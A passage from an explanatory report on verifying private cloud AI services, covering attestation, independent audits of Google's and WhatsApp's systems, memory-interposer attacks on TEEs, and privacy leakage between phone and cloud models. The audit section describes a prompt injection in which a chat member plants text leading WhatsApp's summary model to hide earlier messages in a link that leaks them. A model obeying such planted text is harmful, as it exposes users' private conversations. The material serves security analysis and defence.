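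WhatsApp's Private Processing resembles Apple's design, but more outside companies take part. The app first obtains anonymous credentials, which show that the request comes from a real WhatsApp client without identifying the user. It fetches the keys for Oblivious HTTP from a third party's servers and connects to Meta's gateway through the relay. As it opens an encrypted session directly with the TEE, it checks the attestation and compares the measurement with the third party's ledger. The app encrypts the request with a temporary key that Meta cannot access. For a summary, it should send only the messages the user asked it to summarise. Meta uses confidential virtual machines and graphics chips in a confidential mode.

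Keeping the ledger outside Meta prevents the company from adding or hiding an entry on its own. But Meta still writes the app that checks the ledger, so users need a way to verify the app too. In 2025 Meta promised to publish the code that checks attestations and to provide an in-app record of requests and how the app secured each session.

| Service | Whom the user must still trust | What outsiders can inspect |
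|---|---|---|
| Apple, on its own servers | Apple, which makes the phone, the chips and the software; the relay company, not to share addresses with Apple | The log; software images, up to 90 days late; part of the source code; a simulated server that runs on a Mac |
| Apple, on Google Cloud | Apple for the software; Intel, NVIDIA and Google for the hardware, though two vendors must vouch for the most sensitive parts; the relay company | Apple promises all software images, research tools and access to live servers through its bounty programme; the host software is open source |
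| Google | Google as an organisation, including its AI chips; the relay companies | In 2025, hashes of the server programs, the source code of the connection library and a summary of NCC Group's review; the September 2026 update adds a public software record |
| WhatsApp | Meta for the app and the server software; the makers of the processors and graphics chips; the relay and ledger companies | Meta promised server images, some source code and a wider bug bounty in 2025 |

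The kind of material a company publishes matters as well as the amount. In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple announced a security guide and tools that let anyone study the system, with rewards for serious flaws. Researchers can use these to look for problems Apple did not expect, whereas a list of hashes mainly lets them notice that something has changed. Apple also commissioned an outside auditor to examine its controls over the system that provisions the servers, which matters because a researcher with a simulated server cannot see how a real one entered the data centre. The chip makers' software needs inspection too. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that AMD and Intel have both published code for their TEEs. Intel's comes with extensive documentation and reproducible builds, which let outsiders compile the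 code and compare the result with the official version.

Smaller providers can buy some of these checks. In June 2026 Google Cloud made Intel's attestation service generally available to customers of Confidential Space, its product for companies that want to combine data without showing it to each other. According to Lugani and Narjala's *Verifiable, private AI* (2026), Intel can verify the environment before the workload receives its encryption keys, so the customer doesn't have to rely on Google's assurance. Google also released open-source tools that encrypt prompts between an app and a TEE. Ana's provider rents its servers and could build its service in a similar way. The provider would still need a relay and a public log of its own software, because Ana's phone can use a valid attestation to check which program is running, but not whether anyone independent has inspected it.

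A check on the server also can't protect messages on a compromised phone. Google is adding a TEE to the phone as well as the server. Ang and Jiang (2026), in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*, describe a protected virtual machine that should keep personal data isolated from the main operating system even if an attacker takes over that system completely.

### When the provider has to check the customer's machine

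Sometimes the provider sends its model to a machine it does not control. Suppose a hospital wants to summarise patient letters with the provider's larger model, but its rules forbid the letters from leaving the building. The provider therefore installs the model on a server in the hospital. The hospital's administrators control that server, and anyone who copies the model's weights has the provider's product. The hospital is also at risk, because a tampered model could alter the summaries or leak the letters.

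In September 2026 Microsoft described a pattern for such cases that requires evidence before releasing weights, keys and data. Encrypting the weights on the hospital's disk protects them if someone steals the disk, but they are more exposed once the server decrypts them to run the model. Before decryption, a verifier checks the runtime (the hardware and software that will run the model) and the components it will load.

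Attestation provides the evidence about the runtime. The steps are the same as for Ana's phone, but the hospital's server makes the signed statement and the verifier compares it with an approved baseline. The check must also cover the graphics chip and its drivers, because an unprotected path to the chip could expose the decrypted weights even if the main processor's memory is secure.

The evidence for each component is its provenance, a record of where it came from, which system built it and what went into it. Provenance covers the weights, tool descriptions, agent definitions and the indexes from which a model retrieves documents, since all of these can change the model's behaviour. An ordinary signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since, but it may not show whether an attacker controlled the machine that built the file. Microsoft therefore treats the build machine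 as another runtime that needs attestation, and traces the chain back until it reaches hardware that the verifier accepts.

A review needs evidence about both the server's runtime and the model's provenance. A properly configured hospital server could still load a poisoned model if the verifier checked only the runtime. Checking only provenance could leave an authentic model running on a server where an attacker can copy the weights.

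A server can change after it passes a check, so Microsoft treats the release as a renewable lease. The server must keep producing fresh evidence, and the lease expires when that evidence no longer matches the approved state. The evidence also determines whether the server receives storage, an identity and credentials. The credentials work only in the approved runtime and for a limited set of actions, which makes them less useful if stolen. If an administrator changes a component on site, the change appears as a deviation from the baseline instead of silently becoming part of it.

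Leases are hardest to manage at disconnected sites. If the hospital's internet connection fails, the server can't send new evidence to the provider, and the provider can't tell it to stop. A one-hour lease would cut doctors off from the model during any long outage, but a thirty-day lease would let someone who stole the server keep using the model for up to a month. Microsoft doesn't recommend a length, and no single length would suit both a hospital and a ship that spends weeks at sea.

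Alternatively, the hospital can put the verifier on site, where it can renew leases during an outage. However, the hospital's administrators then have physical access to it, and its list of approved software gets older every day. The verifier also needs a reliable clock, or someone could extend a lease by turning back the time. Following Microsoft's advice to defer risky operations, the hospital might let the model keep summarising letters during an outage but refuse new model files until the connection returns. Even when a lease is well enforced, its expiry does not delete a copy of the weights that someone has already taken out of the protected environment.

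Microsoft's article describes an architecture but reports no trial of it, so it provides no evidence of how often leases would fail or how well hospital staff would cope. A reviewer can use it as a checklist for a particular site, starting with what happens when someone unplugs the network cable.

### What attestation cannot establish

Attestation identifies the software a server is running, but it cannot establish that the software has no security flaws or that a model's answers are safe. If a prompt injection in Ana's flat chat led the cloud model to write a threatening letter to the landlord, every step of the check would still succeed, because the server would be running the model and code that the provider had listed. Microsoft makes the same distinction for its own pattern, which protects weights and data from the machine's host but does not limit what a manipulated model does through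 its authorised tools. Setting those limits requires capability isolation.

In Google's service, a separate server checks answers against Google's policies before they return to the phone. Attestation can confirm that this server is running the expected safety filter, but someone has to test the filter to learn how many harmful answers it misses.

Attestation can show whether a safety test applies to the system in use. If the measurement covers the model's weights and the filter as well as the code around them, a reviewer can confirm that the servers are running the versions the testers examined. If the provider tested one version in March and deployed another in April, the measurements would differ.

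## Independent audits of private cloud services, and attacks on their hardware

Attestation lets Ana's phone verify which program a server is running, but someone still has to read that program, and the code on the phone that checks it, to find security flaws. Google and Meta each hired outside specialists to do this for the services described above, and published the results. The two audits of WhatsApp's service found flaws that would have let a Meta insider read messages while every check on the phone succeeded.

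### The audit of Google's service

NCC Group spent 100 person-days on its audit of Google's Private AI Compute in 2025. According to Anderson and colleagues, 21 days went to the architecture, 20 to attestation and encryption, 44 to selected components and 15 to the public summary. That left 85 person-days to examine a system with its own chips, relay, key store and task manager. Ten consultants worked remotely, with documents and pointers to code from Google.

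Google and NCC Group excluded the phone apps that use the service and the platform of AMD processors with TEEs from the audit's scope. The phone's software holds the public key that is supposed to lead only to genuine servers, and the processors are supposed to isolate those servers from Google's administrators. The audit therefore supports claims about the code between the apps and the processors, but not the claim that the apps and processors themselves work as intended.

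The most notable findings were mild. A malicious app could lock a victim out by using up their quota of certificates, but this would expose no data. The library that sets up encrypted sessions did not tie each session to a full record of its setup messages, which might allow various attacks on the protocol. NCC Group could not determine how exploitable this flaw was and rated the overall risk low.

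The most important privacy finding concerns the relay that hides users' internet addresses. Under particular conditions, the timing of traffic through the relay could reveal who a user was. NCC Group rated the exploitability low. Google called the risk theoretical because requests from many users add enough noise to make it difficult to match requests to users. This is plausible for a busy service, but less so at quiet hours or for a feature that few people use.

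The relay matters because NCC Group concluded, as described above, that Google as a whole organisation could still expose users' data if it decided to. The reviewers write that only hiding users' addresses would then offer any protection against an attack on one chosen user. The timing leak is therefore in the last remaining defence, and its "low" rating reflects how hard it is to exploit today more than how important the relay would be in such an attack.

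### Two audits of WhatsApp's summaries

Meta had NCC Group and Trail of Bits examine WhatsApp's summary service in the first half of 2025. NCC Group's report is *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025). Trail of Bits' full report is *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025).

| | Bakos Lang and colleagues (NCC Group) | Hess and colleagues (Trail of Bits) |
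|---|---|---|
| Effort | 115 person-days | 12 engineer-weeks, or about 60 working days, plus 5 days checking fixes |
| Method | Mainly reading source code; some tests in development environments | Reading code and settings; automated tests with malformed input; starting the server software under altered hypervisors |
| Findings | 21: 3 medium, 14 low, 4 informational | 28: 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational |
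| Outcome | 16 fixed, 4 accepted as risks, 1 not fixed | 16 fixed, 4 partly fixed, 8 open |

Both teams read the iPhone and Android apps as well as the server code, which the Google audit did not do. NCC Group confirmed from the app's code that only the user can start a summary. Trail of Bits found no indication that Meta could see user data during processing on the server or that the service kept it afterwards. Each result applies to a version of the code that Meta was still changing.

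Trail of Bits reported eight high-severity faults, while NCC Group spent twice as long and reported no high-risk ones. Most of that difference comes from how the firms rate faults. NCC Group combines the harm a fault could do with the difficulty of exploiting it into a single risk score, while Trail of Bits rates severity and difficulty separately. Both firms judged that one fault in the attestation check could do serious harm but would be hard to exploit, so NCC Group rated its risk "Low" and Trail of Bits rated its severity "High". A reviewer who compares audits by counting high ratings will be misled, and so will a customer who asks a provider only whether any high risks were found.

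All eight Trail of Bits findings that remain open are rated low or informational, and Meta gave a reason for each. But two findings that Meta only partly fixed are rated high. One is that the phone accepted any genuine AMD processor, whoever owned it. The other is that outsiders can't rebuild the server software from public source code and compare the result. Hess and colleagues thought that, in the version first reviewed, a single engineer could add malicious code that probably nobody would ever discover, including Meta's own security staff. Meta has since automated its builds and now records where each program came from. These changes make it harder for one employee to add malicious code, but they don't let outsiders check the software.

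Trail of Bits' report is also inconsistent about one fault in the fingerprints of model files and prompts. The summary lists it as resolved, but the table of findings lists it as unresolved. The fingerprint covered the contents of the files and their alphabetical order but not their names, so someone could rename files without changing the fingerprint as long as the order stayed the same. The fault is minor, but the inconsistency is a reason to read the table as well as the summary.

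### Four faults in what the attestation covered

In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, Trail of Bits picked out four of the repaired faults, all rated high severity, as lessons for other companies. In each case the cryptography worked correctly, but the phone would have accepted a server it should have refused.

**Data loaded after the measurement.** A WhatsApp server measured its software at startup and then read a settings file supplied by the host machine. The measurement did not include this file. Some of the settings could make the server load and run an additional program with full privileges inside the protected environment. An engineer with access to the host could have used this to copy messages into a log, and the attestation would still have looked valid because the measured software had not changed. Meta could not add the file to the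 measurement because some settings have to vary between machines. The server now accepts only a fixed list of settings, with short values and harmless characters.

**Unmeasured hardware tables.** When an operating system starts, it reads ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware. In a confidential virtual machine, these tables come from the hypervisor, which the machine is supposed to be protected from. A false table could describe an imaginary device with access to the machine's memory, and the operating system would grant that access. Hess and colleagues used this attack to write a value of their choice into memory that should have been out of reach. Meta's new bootloader checks the tables, so tampering changes the measurement.

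**Self-reported patch levels.** AMD regularly repairs the firmware of its security processor, and the WhatsApp app refused servers whose firmware was too old. However, the app took the version number from the attestation, which the firmware itself writes, so compromised old firmware could report a newer version. AMD already issued a certificate for each chip's signing key. This key depends on the firmware version, and old firmware can't compute the key for a newer one, so the app now checks the reported version against the certificate.

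A server created one attestation and reused it for every connection, without the random number from the phone that would have prevented replay. An attacker who broke into the server once could therefore have impersonated it from then on. The app also accepted any genuine AMD processor, so an attacker could have bought one, run the real WhatsApp software on it and attacked it outside Meta, without time pressure. Every attestation now includes a random number from the connection it belongs to.

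Like attestations, software can be stale. The app originally accepted any server version that had ever been in the public record, including versions with known flaws. It now rejects record entries more than 90 days old, which is still a generous limit. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that comparable certificates commonly have limits of about a week, and Trail of Bits suggested that Meta consider 24 hours. If a flaw is discovered the day after a version enters the record, attackers could exploit it for almost three months unless Meta revokes the entry sooner.

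Trail of Bits thinks that negative testing, which means giving a system bad input and confirming that the system rejects it, would have revealed many of the faults. For example, the testers altered a file so that it no longer matched its published fingerprint. The checking program detected the mismatch, printed an error and stopped, but the main service then started anyway. A test that used only correct files would not have revealed this fault.

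### What one audit would have missed

The two firms' tables of findings overlap less than one might expect for the same service in the same months. At least seven faults appear in both when matched by description. The table below lists those seven, followed by some that only one firm listed.

| Fault | NCC Group | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Meta could give a chosen user a special encryption key and so recognise that user's requests | Medium | Medium |
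| The app accepted old server versions indefinitely | Medium | Informational |
| A settings file was outside the measurement | Low | High |
| The app believed the firmware's own version number | Low | High |
| The app accepted AMD processors that were not Meta's | Low | High |
| One type of server could pass for another | Low | High |
| The length of encrypted answers could give something away | Informational | Low |
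| The hypervisor could attach a working network card to the protected machine | Medium | Not listed |
| A chat member could plant text that leaked earlier messages | Low | Out of scope |
| False hardware tables gave access to memory | Not listed | High |
| The servers did not check the graphics chip's attestation | Not listed | High |

The settings file shows how much an auditor's approach can affect how serious a fault appears. NCC Group's reviewers traced the file through the code and found that the attestation did not cover it. They described the consequence as unnoticed changes to network settings and rated it low. Trail of Bits examined what a hostile host could put in the same file and found that it could insert a whole program. Meta fixed the fault, but if it had hired only NCC Group and then run short of time, it could easily have postponed the repair.

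Prompt injection is in only one of the tables because Trail of Bits excluded attacks by malicious users on the model. NCC Group examined them and found one that could be used in Ana's flat chat. Suppose a new flatmate joins and cannot see the older messages. He posts text that instructs the model to put a link in its summary, with pieces of the earlier conversation hidden in the address. When Ana taps the link, her phone sends those pieces to a server he controls. Meta's server would still pass attestation, and no Meta employee would be involved. Meta fixed this by stopping summaries from displaying clickable links, which works whatever the model writes.

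NCC Group, in turn, reviewed Meta's log filter, which Trail of Bits did not review. Meta fixed two faults in the filter.

The tables don't show all the overlap between the two firms' findings. Both firms looked at the public record that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps of WhatsApp's server software. Hess and colleagues found that nothing cryptographic linked one entry to the next, so Cloudflare and Meta together could rewrite earlier entries. Bakos Lang and colleagues noted in their discussion that Meta's documents used a term that implies a tamper-evident log, although the system appeared to have only signed entries. In the version they reviewed, the two companies therefore promised that the record was append-only, but no one could verify it. NCC Group adds that Cloudflare and the relay company, Fastly, have contracts with Meta and none with WhatsApp's users. The main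 deterrent to collusion is the damage to their reputations if someone found out.

The overlap allows only a tentative estimate of how many faults both firms missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Seven of NCC Group's 21 findings were also in Trail of Bits' table. If that share held for all faults, Trail of Bits found about a third of them, and its 28 findings would imply a total of about 84. The firms listed 42 different faults between them, so another 42 would remain.

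That calculation assumes that the firms worked independently on the same unchanging code with the same scope, and that every fault was equally easy to find, none of which was true. Differences in scope reduce the overlap and raise the estimate, while easy faults that everyone finds lower it. The firms also divide problems into findings differently. I would not trust the figure even as a rough estimate, and a provider should not be asked to answer for it. The tables do support the weaker claim that neither audit came close to covering all of the other's findings. NCC Group put in almost twice the effort but had no entry matching two of the faults that Trail of Bits rated high.

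A provider that can afford only one audit should include in that audit some tests with a deliberately hostile host machine, and should publish what the audit excluded alongside the results.

### Attacks through the memory socket

Every repair described so far assumes that data inside the processor stays secret. Neither WhatsApp audit tested that assumption in a laboratory. Trail of Bits' threat model included Meta employees with lasting physical access to the servers, but excluded specialised attacks on the chips. The team discussed what an insider could do through physical tampering in an appendix, but did not try to demonstrate it.

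The weak point is the connection between the processor and its memory. Encryption hides the data in the memory chips, but on AMD's processors, protection against swapping or altering that data depends on a table of who owns which piece of memory. The table is stored in the same chips without cryptographic protection. Bakos Lang and colleagues noticed that memory is encrypted in case an attacker gets access to it, while the table only works if the attacker can't. They wrote that an industrious attacker could build special memory chips and change the table directly.

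In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that take much less effort than that. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket and can observe or change the signals passing through. Each also requires control of the operating system, which the machine's operator already has.

*Battering RAM*, by De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues (2025), used a board that cost about 50 dollars to attack machines with DDR4, the older of the two memory types common in servers. The board behaves normally while the machine starts, so it passes the processor's startup checks. It then redirects some memory addresses to places the attacker controls. On machines with SGX, Intel's older TEE technology for single programs, this allowed the researchers to read and change protected data in plain text. On AMD's SEV-SNP, which WhatsApp's servers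 use, it broke the attestation, so a virtual machine with a back door could pass as a clean one.

*WireTap*, by Seto, Duran and colleagues (2025), describes a passive attack that records memory traffic without altering it. These servers encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Someone who records the traffic can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting anything. The researchers used such patterns to recover the key that an SGX machine uses to sign its attestations. Their equipment cost less than 1,000 dollars and also worked on DDR4.

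*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025), extended the approach to DDR5, the current memory type, again for under 1,000 dollars. It extracted secrets from machines with Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the technologies that protect whole virtual machines and that cloud AI services depend on. With stolen Intel attestation keys, the researchers could make software running outside any TEE look protected. They could also undermine the confidential mode of NVIDIA's graphics chips by showing a user a valid attestation from a chip that was not doing the user's work.

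Stealing a server's attestation key does more damage than reading its memory, which exposes the people whose requests that one server handles. With the key, an attacker can set up an impostor server anywhere and send a fresh, correctly signed attestation to every phone that requests one. The random number that fixed WhatsApp's freshness fault doesn't prevent this, because the impostor can sign that number too.

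Two settings that Trail of Bits recommended would not stop these attacks either. The firm said the app should require AMD's check for duplicated memory addresses and a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software. *Battering RAM* takes effect only after the address check is over. *TEE.fail* reads the signals on the wire, where the hiding feature has no effect. Both settings are still worth having against attackers who can use only software.

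Intel and AMD consider attacks of this kind to be outside what their products promise to resist, and AMD has said that it plans no fix. Hess and colleagues had already stated that AMD's threat model doesn't cover active tampering with memory. The chip makers' position leaves physical protection to whoever runs the building. This is a problem for a service that promises to protect users from its own operator, because the operator may also run the building.

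### Guarded rooms and lists of approved chips

Attackers had already stolen keys from AMD processors before 2025 by disturbing the power supply at the right moment. Keys from some compromised chips are freely available online, according to Hess and colleagues, and AMD was still issuing those chips certificates valid for seven years. AMD can revoke the intermediate certificate above them, but it has no way to revoke a single chip's certificate. It also keeps a copy of the secret from which each chip's keys derive, so a thief could in principle steal that secret from AMD instead of attacking a processor.

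A service that accepts any genuine AMD processor is therefore only as safe as the worst-guarded one in the world. Both WhatsApp audits found this fault, and neither could mark it as fully fixed. An attacker with a stolen key would still have to compromise part of Meta's infrastructure, because the phone also encrypts its traffic for Meta's gateway. Bakos Lang and colleagues documented this extra layer carefully because it looks redundant and an engineer might one day remove it.

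The operators have responded with lists of approved chips. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an external log, which it considers sufficient for now. Outsiders can use the log to audit which machines Meta says it uses. It would be better still for the phone itself to reject chips that aren't on the list, and Meta said it planned a cryptographic check of this kind. Apple keeps a ledger of the Google hardware in its service for the same purpose.

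A list of device identities only keeps out chips that are not on it. If someone fits an interposer to a listed server, the chip's identity still matches. Guarded premises address that problem but don't protect against the use of a processor somewhere else. The operator needs both, and NCC Group assumed this in its favourable judgement on hardware attacks, which depended on the records including device identities. The reviewers also counted the need for custom tools and advanced skills among the obstacles. After *Battering RAM*, the tools are no longer much of an obstacle, so the argument has to rest on the difficulty of getting physical access.

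Trail of Bits recommended records of each processor's custody from purchase to installation, seals that reveal tampering, and outside inspection of the physical controls. Outside inspection matters most for Ana, because her phone can check a signature but not who has been in the server room. Cameras and locked cages stop a visitor, and probably a single dishonest technician, but they might not stop the company from fitting an interposer itself, since it controls the cameras.

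### A server in the customer's building

Physical attacks are a greater problem when the provider installs its model on a customer's premises, as in the hospital example. A data centre has guards, visitor logs and thousands of similar machines, so an attacker must get in, find the right one and work unnoticed. The hospital's server may be in a storage cupboard. Its administrators have a key, a good reason to open the case and as much time as they like, and they can explain an evening's outage as maintenance.

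A list of approved chips gives the provider little assurance here, because the hospital's chip belongs on it. Expiring leases can also be defeated, since someone who has extracted the server's attestation key can sign fresh evidence and keep renewing the lease. The published attacks are laboratory demonstrations, and using one against a particular hospital server would still take skill. But whoever controls the building has physical access to the server, so the provider has to assume they could hire someone with that skill.

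The stakes also change because the hospital already holds the patient letters, so its administrators gain little by stealing them from computer memory. They have more to gain from stealing the model's weights, and that loss would fall on the provider. Patients are at risk mainly if an intruder or a dishonest employee alters the model while the provider's checks continue to pass.

Tamper-evident cases and occasional inspections would help, though a yearly inspection may not reveal a theft of the weights until months later. Separate credentials for each site would stop a key stolen from one site from working anywhere else. The provider may do better to keep the weights of its most valuable model in its own data centre and install a smaller model whose theft it could tolerate at the hospital.

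## Experiments on what leaks between device and cloud

The services described so far send the user's text to a server and then try to protect it there. Other designs keep the private text on the phone and send the cloud something derived from it, such as word probabilities, an altered prompt or intermediate numbers from inside a model. This helps only if nobody can reconstruct the private text from what the phone sends. Researchers test this by attempting the reconstruction on text they already know, so they can measure how much of it they recover.

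*A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists two groups of designs that try to protect a user's request. In one group, a small local model removes or rewrites personal details before the prompt leaves the device. In the other, the local model keeps all the private information, and the cloud model contributes only its general knowledge.

### Two models choosing each word together

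Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding*, studied a design from the second group. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. In collaborative decoding, two models do this at once. The small model on the phone reads the question and the private text, while the large cloud model reads only the question and the answer so far. The system then mixes their probabilities:

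mixed probability = α × cloud model's probability + (1 − α) × local model's probability

Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.3, which gives the local model more weight. The system picks the token with the highest mixed probability, adds it to the answer and repeats the process for the next token.

The probabilities can be mixed on the server or on the phone. In cloud-side fusion, the phone uploads its probabilities and the server picks the token. In edge-side fusion, the server sends its probabilities to the phone, which picks the token and sends it back so the cloud model can continue. The provider can read the whole answer in both cases.

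Working together, a local model with 1.5 billion parameters and a cloud model with 72 billion answered 59.6% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 44.5% for the better of the two models alone.

### Narrowing down a private fact

Suppose Ana's flatmate Ben hasn't paid his share of the repairs, and a chat on her phone shows that he has lost his job. She asks the assistant to write a reminder to a flatmate who owes money. The assistant uses edge-side fusion, so the chat stays on the phone, and the finished note doesn't mention Ben's job.

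Someone at the provider wants to know why the flatmate hasn't paid and starts with a rough guess about four explanations. At one point the cloud model's favourite next word was "please", but the phone chose "no", as in "no rush". Later the favourite was "by", as in "pay by Friday", but the phone chose "in", as in "pay in instalments". The provider trained the local model, so the observer can give a copy of it many made-up chats for each explanation and count how often it leads to those words. With invented numbers, the result might be:

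| Explanation | First guess | Chance of "no" | Guess after "no" | Chance of "in" | Guess after "in" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot | 60% | 10% | 30% | 5% | 7.5% |
| On holiday | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Lost his job | 10% | 50% | 25% | 60% | 75% |
| Ill | 10% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 12.5% |

At each step, the observer multiplies each explanation's current probability by the chance of the chosen word under that explanation, then divides by the total for all four. For the lost job, the first word gives 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 out of a total of 0.20, or 25%. The second gives 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15, again out of 0.20, or 75%, so two harmless words have made an unlikely explanation the most likely one.

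### Measuring the leak

Zhang and colleagues call their measuring method DecodeLeak. They built two benchmarks, each with 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. MedPriv uses medical exam questions, and CommPriv uses questions about everyday stories. In both, the question and options are public, and a supporting passage is private. GPT-5.4 proposed questions that nobody could answer without the passage and marked the phrases that give the answer away. The researchers then checked its choices by hand.

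The main score is the share of tokens in those marked phrases that an honest-but-curious provider could find in its data. At each step, the researchers took the 100 most probable tokens from the local model's uploaded probabilities in cloud-side fusion, or from the cloud model's own predictions in edge-side fusion. Those predictions depend on the tokens the phone has already chosen. They pooled the lists over the whole answer and looked for the marked tokens in the pool. They also gave the lists to the cloud model and asked it to reconstruct the passage.

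On MedPriv, the pool contained 56.6% of the marked tokens in cloud-side fusion and 43.0% in edge-side fusion. The reconstructions recovered 41.1% and 39.2% of the words in the passages, respectively. A second pair of models, from the Llama family, leaked more on the main score, at 68.5% and 58.8%.

These figures probably overstate what the phone revealed. A list of 100 tokens is less than 0.1% of the vocabulary, but an answer could run to 256 tokens, so the pool could in theory hold 25,600 different tokens, or 17% of the vocabulary, although the lists must overlap a great deal in practice. The marked phrases also include ordinary words, such as "office" and "treatment" in an example about a man with heart failure, which a cloud model might list for almost any medical question.

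None of the paper's tables includes a control score for a cloud model that receives nothing from the phone. One result suggests that this score might be well above zero. With the defence for edge-side fusion at its strongest setting, the pair answered only 20.2% of the medical questions correctly, less than the 25% expected from random guessing, but the leakage score was still 25.6%.

The score can also miss a leak. In Ana's case, the word "job" might never appear in any list of 100 tokens. The score for that phrase would then be zero, even though the provider had become fairly sure of the fact.

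### What CoVEIL saves and costs

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence, CoVEIL, that runs on the phone and selects what to send at each step. It weighs how much a piece of data helps the system choose the right token against how much the two models disagree about that token. A large disagreement suggests that the private text influenced the local model. The setting λ determines how much weight privacy gets.

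With cloud-side fusion, CoVEIL cut the main score by 75.7% on MedPriv and 87.2% on CommPriv, and accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. When accuracy was held at about 59% on MedPriv, CoVEIL left 13.4% of the marked tokens exposed, compared with 24.4% and 28.3% for two rival defences.

The formula behind the upload rule shows where the saving comes from. The phone uploads the probability of token *i* only if this quantity is negative:

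g(i) = −(1 − α) · p_local(i) · (s(i) − 1/K) + λ · |p_local(i) − p_cloud(i)|

K is the number of candidate tokens, and s(i) is 1 for the token with the highest mixed probability and 0 for the others. When s(i) is 0, neither part of the formula can be negative, so the phone never uploads those tokens' probabilities. It sends at most one probability per step, for the token the system would have chosen anyway, and λ only determines whether it sends that one. The 75.7% cut on MedPriv matches the result for λ = 0, with the privacy term switched off. Most of the benefit therefore comes from sending one probability instead of the whole list.

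The defended score also leaves out a leak that the same paper measures elsewhere. In cloud-side fusion the server writes the answer, so the provider has the full text, and CoVEIL barely changes that text at its mildest settings. The provider could ignore the uploaded probabilities and apply the edge-side attack to the answer instead. That attack exposed 43.0% of the marked tokens on the same benchmark. Until someone tests both sources together, 43% is a more cautious figure for the defended system than 13%.

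CoVEIL achieves much less in edge-side fusion, where the phone must send a token at every step. The score on MedPriv fell from 43.0% to 40.4%, and accuracy fell from 59.3% to 56.3%. On CommPriv, lowering the score from 36.6% to 35.5% reduced accuracy by almost four points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CoVEIL offers no formal guarantee, unlike several of the defences they compared it with, and that a stronger reconstruction attack might change the results.

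### Noise on the sensitive words

Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, start from the observation that many requests need no protection. "Which country is Tokyo located in?" reveals little about the user, but "I plan to travel solo to Tokyo for three days" reveals when a home may be empty. PRISM handles a request in four steps:

1. The device looks for names of people, places, organisations and so on, and adds up a risk score with a weight for each category. If the request contains a word such as "I" or a person's name, the device marks all the names it found for protection.
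2. A small classifier on the device chooses between the cloud model, the local model and a collaboration between the two.
3. For a collaboration, the device randomly changes the marked names. It may change the category, so that a trip to Tokyo becomes a trip to "Emma", and then the name itself.
4. The cloud model writes a short outline from the altered request. The local model turns the outline into a full answer, using the original request.

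The random changes satisfy local differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the altered name can reveal about the real one. With K possible values, the device keeps the true one with probability

p = e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the others at random. A smaller ε means more noise. The main experiments used 0.3 for the category and 0.7 for the name, a total of 1.0. If there were ten possible cities, the second stage would keep the true one about 18% of the time and pick each of the others about 9% of the time.

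Zhan and colleagues tested PRISM on 160 requests about travel, medicine, banking and general knowledge, using a gaming laptop as the edge device. GPT-4o rated the answers on a scale of 1 to 10. The reported energy use covers only the laptop.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Energy (joules) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model only, no protection | 5.13 | 296 | 8.14 |
| PRISM | 7.92 | 687 | 6.88 |
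| Local model only | 17.84 | 1,574 | 5.09 |
| Noise on every word | 20.56 | 1,708 | 5.72 |
| Noise on all names | 21.22 | 1,771 | 5.94 |

PRISM took less than half the time and energy of the other methods that add noise, and it gave better answers. Part of this advantage comes from sending harmless requests straight to the cloud, and a quarter of the test requests were general-knowledge questions. The savings would probably be smaller for someone who asks mostly about illness and money. The choice of local model can also affect answer quality, which fell to 5.28 with GPT-4o in the cloud when the smallest of four local models wrote the final answer.

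Zhan and colleagues proved PRISM's privacy result but did not run an attack to test it. The proof covers only the names that the device marks in the request. In the paper's medical examples, the patient's name changes to "IBM" but her age, sex and symptoms stay the same. This is a problem because, as the paper explains, hiding the name of a man who owns a black dog does little good if another record also mentions the owner of the black dog. PRISM would probably send "black dog" unchanged because it is not a name.

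The paper also describes the noise setting backwards. It assigns a larger share of ε to the category of highly sensitive names and calls this stronger protection, but in its own formula a larger ε keeps the true value more often. The overall limit for each name still holds, but a developer relying on this description could adjust ε in the wrong direction. For a request with ten names, the combined limit is ten times as loose as the limit for one.

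The proof also doesn't help if the classifier sends a sensitive request to the cloud unaltered. Ana's question about the repairs might look harmless because it contains no names, but the answer depends on who has lost a job. A reviewer should measure how often the classifier makes this mistake on realistic requests.

### Rebuilding a prompt from intermediate numbers

Li and colleagues split one model between the phone and the server, so the server receives intermediate numbers instead of text. They acknowledge that the design cannot replace trusted execution environments (TEEs), computing on encrypted data, or a formal privacy guarantee. Its main measured benefits are speed and accuracy close to the full cloud model's. It cut the time per token by up to 46.1% compared with a simpler split, and scored 54.3% on a general knowledge test, against 54.6% for the full cloud model.

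Li and colleagues list what the provider can observe under each arrangement but do not try to reconstruct any prompts. The server no longer receives plain identifiers of earlier conversations, but the phone sends the cloud model every token it chooses or proposes for the answer, so that the model can check them. If Ana's assistant worked this way, the provider could read her note to the landlord without any attack.

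Attacks on the intermediate numbers can be very effective. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, assume an honest-but-curious provider that knows the layers that run on the device. Their attack, ActInv, has three stages:

1. The attacker starts with random numbers in place of the user's words and runs them through a copy of the device's layers.
2. The attacker compares the result with the numbers the device really sent, then adjusts the input to bring the two closer. ActInv repeats this 2,000 times.
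3. The attacker replaces each set of adjusted numbers with the token whose numbers are closest.

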